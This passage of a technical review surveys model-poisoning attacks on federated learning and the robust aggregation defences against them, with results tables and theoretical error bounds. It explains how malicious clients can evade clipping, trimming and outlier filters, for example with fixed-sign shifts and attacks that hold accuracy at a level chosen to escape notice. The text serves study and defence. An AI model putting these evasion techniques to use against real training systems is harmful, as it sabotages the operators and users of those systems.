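The remedy works less well when clients' data differ. *Clip21* (2023), which uses a similar clipping step for a different purpose, notes that the analysis assumes honest clients share one loss function. Momentum averages away sampling errors but not lasting differences between clients. If each source contributes a standard deviation of 1, momentum with β = 0.99 reduces the spread among honest clients only from 1.41 to 1.00, so malicious clients keep most of their room to shift the average.

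### Attacking from the reference point

Özfatura and colleagues replied that centred clipping gives "a false sense of security". It had withstood attacks that placed malicious updates around the current honest mean, but the server clips around the previous aggregate. Suppose the honest mean is 3 from the previous aggregate, the clipping radius τ is 1, and malicious clients add a harmful shift of 1 at right angles to the line between the two points. Their updates are then √10 ≈ 3.16 from the previous aggregate, so clipping reduces that distance to 1 and the harmful shift to about 0.32.

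However, a client that knows the learning rate can calculate the reference point from the last two global models. If the malicious clients add their shift of 1 to this point instead of to the honest mean, the whole shift gets through.

Centred clipping also does not check the direction of an update within the limit. Özfatura and colleagues used shifts perpendicular to the reference point. Momentum keeps the reference point similar from one round to the next, so these shifts point in similar directions and add up. A check on direction might even have favoured the attacker, because with τ = 0.1 and β = 0.9 the malicious updates had a cosine similarity of 0.77 with the reference point, compared with 0.2 for the average honest update.

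In the tests, five of 25 clients were malicious and could see every honest gradient. With identically distributed data and β = 0.99, the attack lowered accuracy under centred clipping by nearly 35% on CIFAR-10 and 40% on CIFAR-100, but by only 5% to 7% on Fashion-MNIST. On heterogeneous CIFAR-10 data, a trimmed mean with the same momentum held up better than centred clipping, but accuracy still fell by 35%. The model failed to train on this data under centred clipping with τ = 0.1 and momentum, even without an attack.

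Özfatura and colleagues propose making the reference point harder to predict. The server divides the clients into small, partly random groups, clips the average of one group at a time, and moves the reference point after each group. With β = 0.9, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was close to what it was without an attack. The new attack in these tests targeted the old, fixed reference point, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the defence works against an attacker who adapts to the moving one.

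### A fixed direction for thousands of rounds

Many earlier attacks change direction during training. Xie, Fang and Gong (2024), in *Model Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning via Multi-Round Consistency*, measured this for Fang and colleagues' attack on MNIST with a trimmed mean. The attack pushes each parameter against the direction of honest training, which is fairly steady at first. For nearly 1,000 rounds, about 10% of the signs in the malicious updates changed each round, and the model's error was high. In roughly the last 1,500 rounds, more than 40% changed each round, and the model recovered.

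By a rough calculation, sign flips between rounds greatly reduce the attacker's total shift. If each sign flips independently with probability f per round, T steps of size 1 typically add up to about √(T(1 − f)/f). Over 1,000 rounds, that is about 95 with f = 10% and 39 with f = 40%, compared with 1,000 if the sign never flips.

Xie, Fang and Gong's attack, PoisonedFL, chooses a random sign for each parameter at the start and keeps it throughout training. The attacker does not need to see the honest clients' updates, because moving an accurate model far enough in a random direction ruins its accuracy. The malicious clients base the size of their updates on the global model's recent movement, and make them smaller if the model does not seem to be moving in the chosen direction.

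That adjustment matters for rules such as Multi-Krum that reject whole updates. In the supplement to the published paper, huge updates of a fixed scale did about as much damage as adjusted ones against the trimmed mean, the median and norm clipping. Dropping the huge values still shifts a trimmed mean, as explained earlier, and here it shifts in the same direction every round. PoisonedFL's success against trimming therefore depends on repeating the shift and doesn't require small shifts.

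The experiments had 1,200 honest clients and 240 fake ones, an attacker share of 17%. A tenth of the clients took part in each round, and training lasted 6,000 to 10,000 rounds on the image data sets. Xie, Fang and Gong tested nine aggregation methods, of which eight were defences and the ninth was plain averaging:

- the trimmed mean, the median, norm clipping, Multi-Krum and FLTrust
- FLAME, which groups clients by cosine similarity and removes suspicious groups
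- FLCert, which trains several models on separate groups of clients and lets them vote
- FLDetector, which looks for clients whose updates are inconsistent over time

The table shows error rates in per cent. "Best earlier attack" is the most damaging of seven older attacks, five of which had access to every honest update.

| Data | Rule | No attack | Best earlier attack | PoisonedFL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
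| MNIST | Trimmed mean | 2.1 | 11.3 | 88.7 |
| MNIST | Norm clipping | 2.3 | 31.0 | 90.3 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Trimmed mean | 15.4 | 28.3 | 85.4 |
| Fashion-MNIST | Norm clipping | 15.6 | 43.7 | 86.3 |
| Purchase | Trimmed mean | 8.4 | 70.0 | 53.9 |
| Purchase | Norm clipping | 8.3 | 26.0 | 70.7 |
| CIFAR-10 | Trimmed mean | 34.7 | 67.7 | 90.0 |
| CIFAR-10 | Norm clipping | 35.0 | 90.0 | 90.0 |
| FEMNIST | Trimmed mean | 25.6 | 41.5 | 75.2 |
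| FEMNIST | Norm clipping | 26.2 | 95.5 | 95.5 |

Across all nine methods and five data sets, PoisonedFL raised the model's error to about the level of random guessing or worse in 29 of 45 cases. Random guessing gives an error of 90% on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST and CIFAR-10. The smallest increase in error was 15.8 percentage points, for FLAME on Purchase. Norm clipping limits what each round can contribute, but not the total over thousands of rounds. It did badly even though the server set the limit to the average norm of the honest updates, which a real server would not know.

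Changes of direction cannot fully explain why earlier attacks were weak. On Purchase with a trimmed mean, Fang and colleagues' attack did more damage than PoisonedFL. Baruch and colleagues' attack should keep a nearly constant direction, yet with z = 0.74 it raised the trimmed mean's error on CIFAR-10 only from 34.7% to 35.2%. The same attack did serious harm in Özfatura and colleagues' setting, where the formula they used gives a z of just 0.25. The two experiments used different networks and client training, and the strength of the honest clients' pull relative to the shift may also have differed.

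FLDetector compares clients' updates across rounds, but it classified all the malicious clients as honest because their updates were so consistent. Xie, Fang and Gong then tried the opposite test, looking for clients that rarely change the signs of their updates. It detected the basic attack but failed once the malicious clients varied a small share of their signs at random, and the model still did no better than random guessing. They also had the server rescale the model's total change since the start of training. This lowered the error on the Purchase dataset, but the error remained high because rescaling does not correct the direction of the change.

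In their 2025 version, Xie, Fang and Gong again report that PoisonedFL defeated all eight defences. Those defences did not include client momentum with centred clipping, the remedy designed for repeated shifts. That remedy might work less well in their setup than in Karimireddy and colleagues' tests, because each client in their setup took part in only about one round in ten.

Feedback from earlier rounds can also help targeted poisoning. *Stealth by Conformity* (McGaughey, Martínez del Rincón and Alouani, 2025) presents CHAMP, an attack in which a malicious client adapts to signs that its previous update influenced the model. The paper reports an average rise of 47.07% in attack success across nine robust aggregation rules. The gains were much smaller for the trimmed mean and the median, with none on Fashion-MNIST.

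### Lowering accuracy to a chosen level

An attacker can also stop before the model collapses. *Performance Guaranteed Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (Pan, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes FedSA, an attack that aims for a chosen accuracy. The attacker first obtains a reference model with lower accuracy, for instance by stopping training early. In each round, the malicious clients compare the global model with this reference and send updates that steer the global model towards the target. The method comes from control engineering, where it keeps a system on course despite disturbances. In the one-parameter example above, the attacker would adjust the push b until it balances the honest pull at the chosen distance.

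In the main tests, five of 50 clients were malicious. On CIFAR-10, FedSA lowered accuracy under the trimmed mean from 66.3% to 52.5% with a target accuracy of 55%, and under norm clipping from 66.8% to 50.3% with a target of 50%. The table gives accuracy in per cent on two other data sets, including Tiny ImageNet, a collection of small photographs.

| Data | Target | Trimmed mean, no attack | Trimmed mean, attack | Norm clipping, no attack | Norm clipping, attack |
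|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 80 | 98.0 | 78.8 | 98.0 | 79.9 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 45 | 55.8 | 45.5 | 56.8 | 43.1 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 40 | 55.8 | 40.1 | 56.8 | 38.7 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 35 | 55.8 | 34.3 | 56.8 | 35.5 |

Most of these results are within two points of the target. FedSA is designed to do less damage than it could. In the same CIFAR-10 tests, Baruch and colleagues' attack lowered the trimmed mean's accuracy to 41.6%.

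Pan and colleagues also prove that the global model reaches the target, but the proof assumes that the aggregate responds smoothly to the malicious updates. A trimmed mean does not respond smoothly, because a small change in a value changes the aggregate if the server keeps that value and has no effect if the server drops it. The evidence for trimming therefore comes from the experiments.

The attacker can also choose how quickly accuracy approaches the target, which makes it possible to avoid a sudden drop. If the reference model comes from stopping training early, the final model may look undertrained. An operator who sees accuracy level off at 52% could plausibly blame difficult data or poor settings, but one who knew that similar models usually reach 66% on similar data would have good reason to investigate. Pan and colleagues tested whether aggregation rules would stop the attack, but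 did not test whether people would notice it.

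## What no test of outliers can guarantee

A server that rejects outliers relies on three premises, each of which can fail: harmful updates lie far from honest ones, honest updates lie close together, and the average of the remaining updates is harmless.

Malicious clients can do harm by all shifting their updates slightly in the same direction, so harmful updates need not lie far from honest ones. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) describes a more extreme attack called "mimic", in which every malicious client copies the update of one honest client. No test of distance or direction can reject the copies without also rejecting the original. The copies do harm because the server counts one client's data several times.

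Honest updates lie close together only if clients hold similar data. Suppose that of 101 honest clients, 51 send 1 and 50 send −1. Their mean is 0.01, but the median is 1, and Krum also returns one of the two extremes. Karimireddy and colleagues saw the same effect on MNIST with 20 honest clients who held different digits, some much rarer than others. Plain averaging reached 98.8% accuracy and the median only 80.4%, about what a model would score if it learned only the two or three most common digits.

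The average that remains after trimming can still be harmful. As the ten-client example showed, a trimmed mean moves even when the server drops every malicious value, because the server also drops honest values at the other end.

A better test can repair some of these failures. Others would remain however cleverly the server examined the updates.

### One coordinate, total distance and shared direction

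In the earlier example, ten of 50 clients submit the honest mean plus σ = 0.01 in each of d = 1,000,000 coordinates. A test of single coordinates does not flag them, since about a third of honest values lie further than σ from the mean. As shown earlier, a test of total distance does not flag them either.

The difference appears when the server measures how far an update deviates in the direction of the shift. It does this by adding up the update's million deviations and dividing by √d = 1,000. An honest client's deviations are positive in some coordinates and negative in others, so they mostly cancel, and the result has a standard deviation of only σ. The malicious deviations all have the same sign, so the result is 1,000,000 × 0.01/1,000 = 10.

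| Measurement | Typical honest update | Malicious update |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation in one coordinate | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Distance from the honest mean | 10 | 10 |
| Deviation along the shared direction | 0.01 | 10 |

The malicious updates are therefore √d = 1,000 honest standard deviations out along this direction. That figure assumes that honest coordinates vary independently. If every pair of coordinates had a correlation of just 0.01, the honest standard deviation along the shared direction would rise from 0.01 to about 1. The malicious updates would then be only 10 standard deviations out, though still conspicuous to a server that knew which direction to check.

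Small changes in many coordinates can also add up to a large change in the aggregate. A change of 0.01σ in each of a million coordinates has a total length of 10σ. Fenaux, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Hammer and Anvil*, attacked a rule called median of means, which puts the clients into random groups, averages each group and takes the median of those averages in every coordinate. With two malicious clients out of 20, their planted error on CIFAR-10 worked 99.8% of the time. The median moved only slightly in any one coordinate, but together these shifts changed the model substantially.

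In Fenaux and colleagues' theory, outlier tests and robust aggregation rules work better the further the average malicious update is from the average honest one. But any such defence must accept some updates for the model to learn, so it also accepts malicious ones that deviate little enough. Fine-tuning the finished model on a small trusted data set removes weakly planted errors but not strongly planted ones, so Fenaux and colleagues combine the two kinds of defence. An attacker who saw every honest update did not defeat any of their three best combinations, but it is still a conjecture that some combination can stop attacks at every distance.

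These results concern targeted poisoning, where the attacker has to keep the model accurate on everything outside the target. The theory also reduces each attack to a single distance. A distance of 10 could come from a deviation of σ in each of a million coordinates or 1,000σ in one, and different tests would detect these two attacks.

### Searching for the shared direction

The server doesn't know the direction of the shift in advance, but several clients that deviate in the same way leave a trace in the updates. Divide-and-conquer, the defence that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr proposed alongside their attacks in 2021, looks for that trace. Methods of this kind are known as spectral filtering. The server:

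1. picks 10,000 coordinates at random, because the calculation would be too expensive on all of them
2. subtracts the mean of all the updates it received
3. finds the direction in which the updates vary most
4. scores each update by its squared deviation along that direction and removes the m updates with the highest scores
5. averages the rest.

It can repeat the first four steps with other random coordinates and keep only the clients that pass every time.

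In the example, the malicious updates pull the overall mean a distance of 2 towards themselves. Along the direction they share, they lie 8 from that mean and the honest updates lie about 2 from it, so the variance is 0.2 × 8² + 0.8 × 2² = 16. No honest client shares its deviation with anyone else, so the variance along an honest client's own deviation is only about 10²/50 = 2. The direction of greatest variance is therefore almost exactly the attack's direction. The malicious updates score about 64 and the honest ones about 4, so the server removes the ten malicious updates. Using a random 10,000 coordinates shrinks all these distances tenfold but doesn't change the comparison.

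Spectral filtering can also miss the attack. The variance the attack adds is proportional to the square of the shift, and at a shift of about 0.32σ per coordinate it is no greater than the variance along an honest client's own deviation. The filter may then choose the wrong direction, even though the malicious updates still lie 320 honest standard deviations out along the direction of the attack. Fifty updates are far too few to estimate how much honest clients normally vary in each of a million dimensions.

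If the filter misses the malicious clients, it removes ten honest ones instead, which raises the attackers' share from 20% to 25%. The average moves by about 0.08σ per coordinate. This shift is smaller than the sampling error of a single round, but 100 rounds of shifts in the same direction add up to 8σ.

Shejwalkar and Houmansadr cite a theorem with a seemingly much stronger guarantee, but it applies to complete distributions, as if the server had unlimited honest and malicious updates. Under that assumption, a spectral test can separate the two groups if the squared distance between their means is at least 6σ²/ε, where ε is the attacker share and σ² bounds the variance of each group in every direction. With ε = 0.2, a distance of 5.5σ is enough, or 0.0055σ per coordinate.

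In the experiments, 20% of clients were malicious and knew all the honest updates. The table shows the largest accuracy loss, in percentage points, under any of the attacks.

| Data | Best earlier rule | Divide-and-conquer |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, AlexNet | 36.8 | 6.1 |
| CIFAR-10, VGG11 | 32.5 | 6.3 |
| Purchase | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| MNIST | 2.5 | 1.9 |

On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum was the best earlier rule, while the trimmed mean lost 45.8 points with AlexNet. In each row, the divide-and-conquer figure comes from an attack that Shejwalkar and Houmansadr designed against their own defence, in which the attacker knows everything except the random choice of coordinates. They also found that the filter accepted many malicious updates only when those updates lay close to the honest mean and did little harm.

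The gains on Purchase and MNIST are smaller than the paper's introduction suggests. The introduction reports losses of 11.6 and 4.4 points for existing rules, but these are the median's figures. AFA, a rule that filters updates by cosine similarity, lost only 3.4 and 2.5 points in the same tests.

On the heterogeneous FEMNIST data, whether the more sophisticated filter did better than the trimmed mean depended on what the attacker knew. Attackers who could not see the honest updates lowered accuracy with the filter by at most 12.7 points from 86.6%, about half the trimmed mean's largest loss of 25.2 points. When attackers could see the honest updates, the Min-Sum attack lowered accuracy with the filter by 79.3 points, while the trimmed mean's largest loss was 29.7.

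Shejwalkar and Houmansadr explain that honest updates on FEMNIST do not point in a single direction. Suppose, in the 50-client example, ten honest clients share an unusual kind of data that moves their updates by 15 in some direction. The variance along that direction is 0.2 × 0.8 × 15² = 36, compared with 16 for the attack, so the server removes the ten unusual clients and keeps the ten malicious ones.

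### Two worlds with the same updates

The filter removed the wrong group in that example because it relied on variance. A different test might have removed the right one. But malicious clients can also send exactly what honest clients with unusual data would send, and then no test can tell the two groups apart.

Allouah and colleagues make this precise with the definition of robustness behind the constant κ in *Fixing by Mixing*. An aggregation rule F is robust with constant κ if, for any n updates x_1, …, x_n and any group S of n − m of them,

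‖F(x_1, …, x_n) − x̄_S‖² ≤ κ × (average of ‖x_i − x̄_S‖² over the group S),

where x̄_S is the group's mean. The server doesn't know which clients are honest, so the inequality has to hold for every group of n − m clients that might be.

Suppose the server receives one number from each of 100 clients, at most 20 of which are malicious. Eighty clients send 0 and 20 send 1. There are at least two ways this could have happened:

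- The clients that sent 0 are honest and those that sent 1 are malicious. The honest mean is 0 and the honest variance is also 0, so the definition allows no error and the server has to return exactly 0.
- The clients that sent 1 are honest and have unusual data, while 20 of those that sent 0 are malicious. The honest clients sent sixty 0s and twenty 1s, as in the earlier example of skewed values, with a mean of 0.25 and a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875.

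The server receives the same 100 numbers in both cases, so it has to return 0 in both. In the second case, its squared error is 0.25² = 0.0625, a third of the honest variance. For general m and n, the honest mean in the second case is m/(n − m) and the variance is m(n − 2m)/(n − m)². Dividing the squared mean by the variance gives m/(n − 2m), the lower limit on κ stated earlier.

The server could compromise and return 0.125. This breaks the definition, which allows no error in the first case, but it halves the largest error, and no other choice would do better in both cases.

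Longer training does not help either. Suppose a parameter value of 0 best fits the data of 80 clients and a value of 1 best fits the data of the other 20. If those 20 are malicious, the best model for the honest clients is 0. If they are honest and 20 of the other 80 are malicious, the best model is 0.25. Any single answer is at least 0.125 away from one of these two values. A record of earlier rounds overcomes the limit on memoryless rules, but it does not help here because the same 20 clients pull towards 1 in every round of both cases.

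Allouah and colleagues prove that this holds for any learning algorithm. If G² is again the variance of the honest clients' gradients, the squared length of the honest gradient at the final model can be as large as

¼ × m/(n − 2m) × G².

With 20% malicious clients, training may therefore end at a point where the honest gradient still has length 0.29G, whatever the server does. Karimireddy and colleagues had proved a bound of the same order and illustrated the dilemma with a single "weird" client, which might be an attacker the server should ignore or a valuable source of specialised data. They called the bound "a very strong negative result" that might rule out robustness in real federated learning.

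### What the constants say about particular rules

The lower limit on κ falls towards zero as the attacker share does. So does κ for the trimmed mean, but not for the median or Krum. The table gives the values of κ that Allouah and colleagues proved sufficient. The trimmed mean's value assumes b = m, and Krum's is for a slightly modified version of the rule.

| Rule | Formula for κ | 1% malicious | 20% malicious |
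|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest possible | m/(n − 2m) | 0.01 | 0.33 |
| Trimmed mean | 6m/(n − 2m) × (1 + m/(n − 2m)) | 0.06 | 2.67 |
| Median | 4(1 + m/(n − 2m))² | 4.08 | 7.11 |
| Krum | 6(1 + m/(n − 2m)) | 6.06 | 8.00 |

The factor of 6 for the trimmed mean comes from the proof. The values the server keeps and the values honest clients sent can differ in at most 3m places, and a further step doubles this. Using the exact worst case of 0.33 calculated earlier lowers the guaranteed bound on the trained model's remaining gradient from 3.3G to 1.2G, much closer to the unavoidable 0.29G.

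The large constants for the median and Krum partly reflect real error, not only loose proofs. If half the honest clients send −1 and half send 1, a single malicious client can make the result 1, while the honest mean is 0. The squared error then equals the variance of the honest values, however many honest clients there are.

The guarantee also weakens if the server guards against more attackers than there are. *Trade-off in Estimating the Number of Byzantine Clients in Federated Learning* proves that if the server guards against m̂ malicious clients when m of the n clients are malicious, κ is at least m̂/(n − m − m̂). With 100 clients, ten of them malicious, this lower bound is 0.13 if the server guards against ten, 0.29 for 20 and 0.5 for 30. If the server guards against 20 and nobody attacks, the bound is still 0.25, so the aggregate can be half the honest clients' standard deviation away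 from their mean.

Meeting the definition doesn't guarantee that the server trains the intended model. *Byzantine-Robust Distributed SGD* (2026) constructs, for any κ, a rule that satisfies the inequality in every round but makes the server minimise a different function from the honest clients' average loss, so training can converge smoothly to the wrong model. A second construction shows that the same error can occur when clients send momentum.

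### Bucketing

Part of the damage from heterogeneous data is avoidable, because rules such as the median and Krum do much worse than the lower limit requires. Two methods reduce the differences between updates before the server applies its usual rule.

Bucketing, from Karimireddy and colleagues, randomly groups clients into buckets of s and averages each bucket. The server then applies the median, Krum or another rule to the bucket averages. The median of fifty-one 1s and fifty −1s is 1, although their mean is close to 0. If these values are put into buckets of two, many buckets contain one of each and average 0, so the median of the bucket averages is more likely to be near the true mean. On average, buckets of two halve the variance between inputs.

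However, one malicious client can corrupt a whole bucket. Splitting 100 clients, 20 of them malicious, into buckets of two gives 50 buckets. If each malicious client lands in a different bucket, the attacker controls 20 of the 50, which doubles the attacker's share from 20% to 40%. With buckets of three, that share could reach about 60%, and no aggregation rule would offer any guarantee.

The table shows percentage accuracy on MNIST with heterogeneous data. In the first test, no client attacked, and some digits were much rarer than others. In the second, five of the 25 clients copied an honest client. Each bucket held two clients.

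| Rule | No attack | No attack, buckets | Copying | Copying, buckets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8 | 98.7 | 92.7 | 92.7 |
| Centred clipping | 98.8 | 98.8 | 91.5 | 92.6 |
| Geometric median | 82.6 | 97.3 | 78.9 | 91.2 |
| Median | 80.4 | 95.6 | 64.3 | 78.6 |
| Krum | 89.9 | 93.3 | 37.3 | 53.2 |

The geometric median is the point with the smallest total distance to all the updates. Without an attack, bucketing recovered most of the accuracy that the two medians lost, and under the copying attack it recovered much of it. But plain averaging, which discards nothing, did at least as well as every other rule under the copying attack. The tests did not include the trimmed mean. With identically distributed data, copying had little effect, and every rule stayed above 90% accuracy.

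Bucketing reduces variance only on average over the random groupings. Allouah and colleagues point out that in some rounds, similar clients end up together. For example, if every update is 1 or −1 and each bucket contains only one of these values, the bucket averages differ as much as the original updates did. Such rounds give an attacker the best opportunity. When Shejwalkar and Houmansadr combined divide-and-conquer with resampling, the forerunner of bucketing, on FEMNIST, the largest loss caused by an attacker who could not see the honest updates rose from 12.7 to 79.1 points.

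### Nearest-neighbour mixing

In nearest-neighbour mixing, which does not use random groups, the server replaces each update with the average of its n − m nearest neighbours, including the update itself, and then applies its usual rule.

Suppose 45 honest clients send −1, 45 honest clients send 1, and ten malicious clients also send 1. The honest mean is 0, but the median of all 100 values is 1. With mixing, the server first replaces each update with the average of the 90 values nearest to it, then takes the median. For a client that sent 1, those values are all 55 of the 1s and 35 of the −1s, which average 0.22. For a client that sent −1, they are 45 of each, which average 0. The median of the mixed values is 0.22, so mixing reduces the error from 1 to 0.22, a fall of more than three quarters.

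Mixing does not help in the ambiguous case with eighty 0s and twenty 1s. Each 0 has eighty 0s as its nearest neighbours and stays at 0. Each 1 becomes the average of twenty 1s and sixty 0s, which is 0.25. A median or trimmed mean of the mixed values still returns 0. If the 1s came from honest clients, the error is 0.25, as before.

Allouah and colleagues prove that mixing changes a rule's constant from κ to at most 8m/(n − m) × (κ + 1). This bound shrinks as the attacker share falls, which gives the median and Krum the right order of error. With 1% malicious clients, the median's proven constant drops from 4.08 to 0.41, but with 20% it rises from 7.11 to 16.2. The formula improves the median's constant only when the attacker share is below about 9%. For the trimmed mean, the proven constant gets worse at both 1% and 20%. Where the proven constant gets worse, the evidence for mixing comes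 from experiments.

Those experiments used MNIST with extremely heterogeneous data and 17 clients, four of them malicious. Accuracy without an attack was 98.0%. The table shows the lowest result across five attacks, where each result is the best accuracy the model reached during training.

| Rule | Alone | With bucketing | With mixing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trimmed mean | 27.5 | 42.8 | 79.0 |
| Median | 19.5 | 42.8 | 75.2 |
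| Geometric median | 57.9 | 39.8 | 75.3 |
| Krum | 10.2 | 36.1 | 70.1 |

Mixing helped every rule, but the trimmed mean improved almost entirely against crude attacks. Its accuracy rose from 36.9% to 94.8% when malicious clients reversed their labels and from 27.5% to 84.8% when they reversed the sign of their updates. Against the small shared shift of Baruch and colleagues, it rose only from 76.2% to 79.0%, well within the variation between runs. Bucketing lowered accuracy against that same attack to 55.9%. With 17 clients in buckets of two, the trimmed mean had nine inputs and dropped four at each end, leaving only the median.

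Mixing brings dissimilar honest updates closer together, but it cannot identify a small bias that malicious updates add to the honest mean, because those updates are near neighbours of all the others. Theoretical work still uses mixing. *Byzantine-Robust Federated Representation Learning* (2026) relies on it to reduce κ to the order of m/n.

### How many attackers are too many

The lower limit on error depends on lasting differences between honest clients' gradients, and Karimireddy and colleagues describe a case where those differences disappear. A very large model may be able to fit every honest client's data perfectly. All the honest gradients are then zero, so a malicious client that keeps sending nonzero gradients is easy to notice.

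Karimireddy and colleagues assume that the average squared distance between honest gradients and their mean is at most B² times the squared length of the mean. The disagreement then shrinks as the model improves, and they prove that training can reach a point where the honest gradient vanishes, provided B² < 1/(60cδ). Here δ is the attacker share and c is a constant that depends on the aggregation rule. Even with c = 1, an attacker share of 20% requires B to be below 0.29, so honest gradients must typically differ from their mean by less than a third of its length. They consider it realistic that large models fit everyone's data, but no model can do so if two hospitals label the same kind of scan differently.

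Larger values of B reduce the number of attackers that any server can withstand. Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2023), in *Robust Distributed Learning*, combine both kinds of disagreement, so that the average squared distance may be up to G² + B² times the squared length of the mean gradient. They show that the attacker share at which all guarantees fail is then lower than the usual one half. *From Inexact Gradients to Byzantine Robustness* (2026) gives the limit as

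m/n ≤ 1/(B² + 2).

This follows from the definition of robustness, which allows a squared error of κ times the honest variance. If κB² reaches 1, the permitted error is as long as the honest gradient and can cancel it. Substituting the lowest possible κ, m/(n − 2m), gives the formula above. The limit is one half if B = 0, a third if B = 1 and a sixth if B = 2. In the million-parameter example, honest updates lie at a distance of 10 from a mean of length 5. If that spread came from lasting differences in data and always stayed in proportion to the mean, B would be 2, and an attacker share of 17% would be enough to defeat any rule.

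If half the clients are attackers, the server cannot identify the honest clients even when they agree perfectly. Suppose 50 clients send 0 and the other 50 send 1. Either group could be the honest one, so the definition requires the server to return both exactly 0 and exactly 1, which is impossible. Counting clients, measuring distances and searching for shared directions all treat the two groups alike, so only information from outside the updates can show which group is honest.

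These theorems assume that most of the clients taking part are honest. Like the condition m ≤ b, this assumption can fail by chance when the server samples its clients. If attackers hold 40% of a large population and the server samples ten clients per round, at least half of the sample is malicious in about 37% of rounds. With 100 clients per round, this happens in about 3% of rounds.

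## How much damage to expect under realistic conditions

Most of the damage reported so far comes from experiments in which the attacker controls about 20% of the clients. The malicious clients usually coordinate. In many experiments every client takes part in every round, and in some the attacker sees all the honest updates. Researchers disagree about whether an attacker could meet these conditions in a deployed system.

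### The sceptical case

*Back to the Drawing Board* (Shejwalkar, Houmansadr and colleagues, 2021) argues that deployed systems are much safer than the attack literature suggests. Two of its four authors had designed the Min-Max and Min-Sum attacks, and the other two worked at Google.

One argument against assuming a large attacker share is that it would be expensive to obtain. Google's Gboard keyboard has about a billion installations, so a 25% share would mean about 250 million phones. The attacker would have to buy or hijack the devices, avoid detection, and keep the malicious code working as the app changes. Anyone with that much control over people's phones could make money more directly, through advertising fraud or ransomware. An insider at the app's developer might reach a large share, but would probably control the server as well.

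Shejwalkar and colleagues estimate that an attacker could plausibly control no more than 0.1% of clients for data poisoning and 0.01% for model poisoning, which requires breaking into the device's software. These limits come from surveys and discussions among specialists, and nobody has checked them against a count of compromised devices.

They also argue that a server training on phones picks only a small fraction of the clients in each round. The experiments had 34,000 clients on FEMNIST, 5,000 on Purchase and 1,000 on CIFAR-10, with 25 to 50 taking part per round. The table shows percentage accuracy under plain averaging, from the paper's introduction.

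| Data | No attack | Data poisoning, 0.1% of clients | Model poisoning, 0.01% of clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| FEMNIST | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.4 |
| CIFAR-10 | 86.6 | 85.1 | 82.9 |
| Purchase | 85.4 | 85.3 | 76.4 |

Shejwalkar and colleagues conclude that even plain averaging is highly robust in practice, but the last column only weakly supports this. A loss of nine or ten points is not small. The paper is also inconsistent about FEMNIST, as a later section gives the loss from model poisoning as about 2 points instead of 10. The CIFAR-10 figure cannot come from a fixed set of malicious clients, because 0.01% of 1,000 clients is a tenth of a client.

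They report the best accuracy the model reached in any round, and they note that under plain averaging, one malicious client is enough to stop all further learning. On FEMNIST, with 50 clients per round and 0.01% of clients malicious, a malicious client takes part in about one round in 200. The reported accuracy may therefore largely be what the model had reached before the first attack. An operator could return to that model only with saved copies and some way to tell which was best.

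The evidence for servers with a defence is much stronger. With norm clipping, Multi-Krum or a trimmed mean, no attack lowered accuracy by more than 1 point at the shares of malicious clients judged plausible in the study, and in most settings this also held at 1%. To test whether small effects would add up, the study also ran the strongest attacks for 5,000 rounds with 0.1% malicious clients. The trimmed mean and Multi-Krum were unaffected, and norm clipping lost less than 5 points. These runs predate PoisonedFL, an attack that keeps its direction fixed throughout training.

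Norm clipping did about as well as the more elaborate rules and takes less computation. Its computation grows in proportion to the number of clients in a round, while Multi-Krum's grows with the square of that number, which matters when a server handles up to 5,000 updates at once. The trimmed mean lost more accuracy than norm clipping on FEMNIST when attackers made up 10% of clients.

The data-poisoning results depend on how many examples a malicious client can use. In the main tests, each malicious client trained on 20,000 to 50,000 mislabelled examples, whereas honest clients held about 20 on average on FEMNIST and 50 on CIFAR-10. When Shejwalkar and colleagues limited the poisoned data to 1,000 times the honest average, the damage on those two data sets was negligible with up to 1% malicious clients, even under plain averaging. They recommend capping the amount of data each client trains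 on, but this does not protect against a client that writes its update directly instead of computing it from data.

### What a share of 0.1% does to the average

With equal weights, a plain average moves by the attackers' share of the group times the shift in their updates. If malicious clients shift their updates by 1σ, the average moves by 0.2σ when they make up 20% of the group and by 0.001σ when they make up 0.1%. In the million-parameter example, the displacement falls from 2 to 0.01.

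The smaller figure is an average over many rounds. If the server draws 50 clients, about 95% of rounds include no malicious client. Nearly all the others include one, which moves the average by 0.02σ. The sampling error of 50 honest updates is σ/√50, or 0.14σ, which is seven times as large.

A shift in a constant direction eventually outgrows the sampling error, but at 0.001σ per round this takes about 20,000 rounds, by which point both have accumulated to about 20σ. At a share of 20%, the shift exceeds the sampling error in the first round. The honest clients also pull the model back. In the earlier one-parameter example, the damage grew with the square of the push, so a push 200 times weaker does 40,000 times less damage.

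This arithmetic assumes a limit on the size of each update, which norm clipping provides. Without a limit, the one malicious client in a round of 50 could shift its update by 1,000σ and move the average by 20σ. On this arithmetic, the sceptics are right about clipping but wrong about plain averaging.

It also assumes equal weights. If the server weights clients by the number of examples they declare, and the malicious 0.1% each declare 100 times the average, they get 9% of the total weight.

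### Fake clients

Cao and Gong (2022), in *MPAF*, reply that an attacker can register fake clients instead of compromising real users' phones. This is far cheaper because one computer can imitate many devices. The fake clients have no genuine training data and know only the global models that the server sends them. In MPAF, they all pull the global model towards a fixed, inaccurate one.

The tests had 1,000 genuine clients and usually 100 fake ones, or 9% of the total. Under plain averaging, ten fake clients were enough to reduce the model to random guessing. Under a trimmed mean on Purchase, 100 fake clients lowered accuracy by 32% and 250 lowered it by 49%, even though the server knew how many fake clients were in each round and trimmed accordingly. With norm clipping added, the best accuracy under attack on Fashion-MNIST was 68% with any clipping limit, compared with 85% without an attack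 or clipping.

Cao and Gong varied the fraction of clients sampled per round from 1% to 100% and found that it made little difference to protection against the attack. Sampling leaves the average share of malicious clients unchanged, so it helps only when that share is so small that most rounds contain no malicious client.

Cao and Gong also object to the sceptics' reasoning about plain averaging. They argue that security is about the worst case, and that a malicious client picked near the end of training can ruin the final model, however unlikely it is to be picked then.

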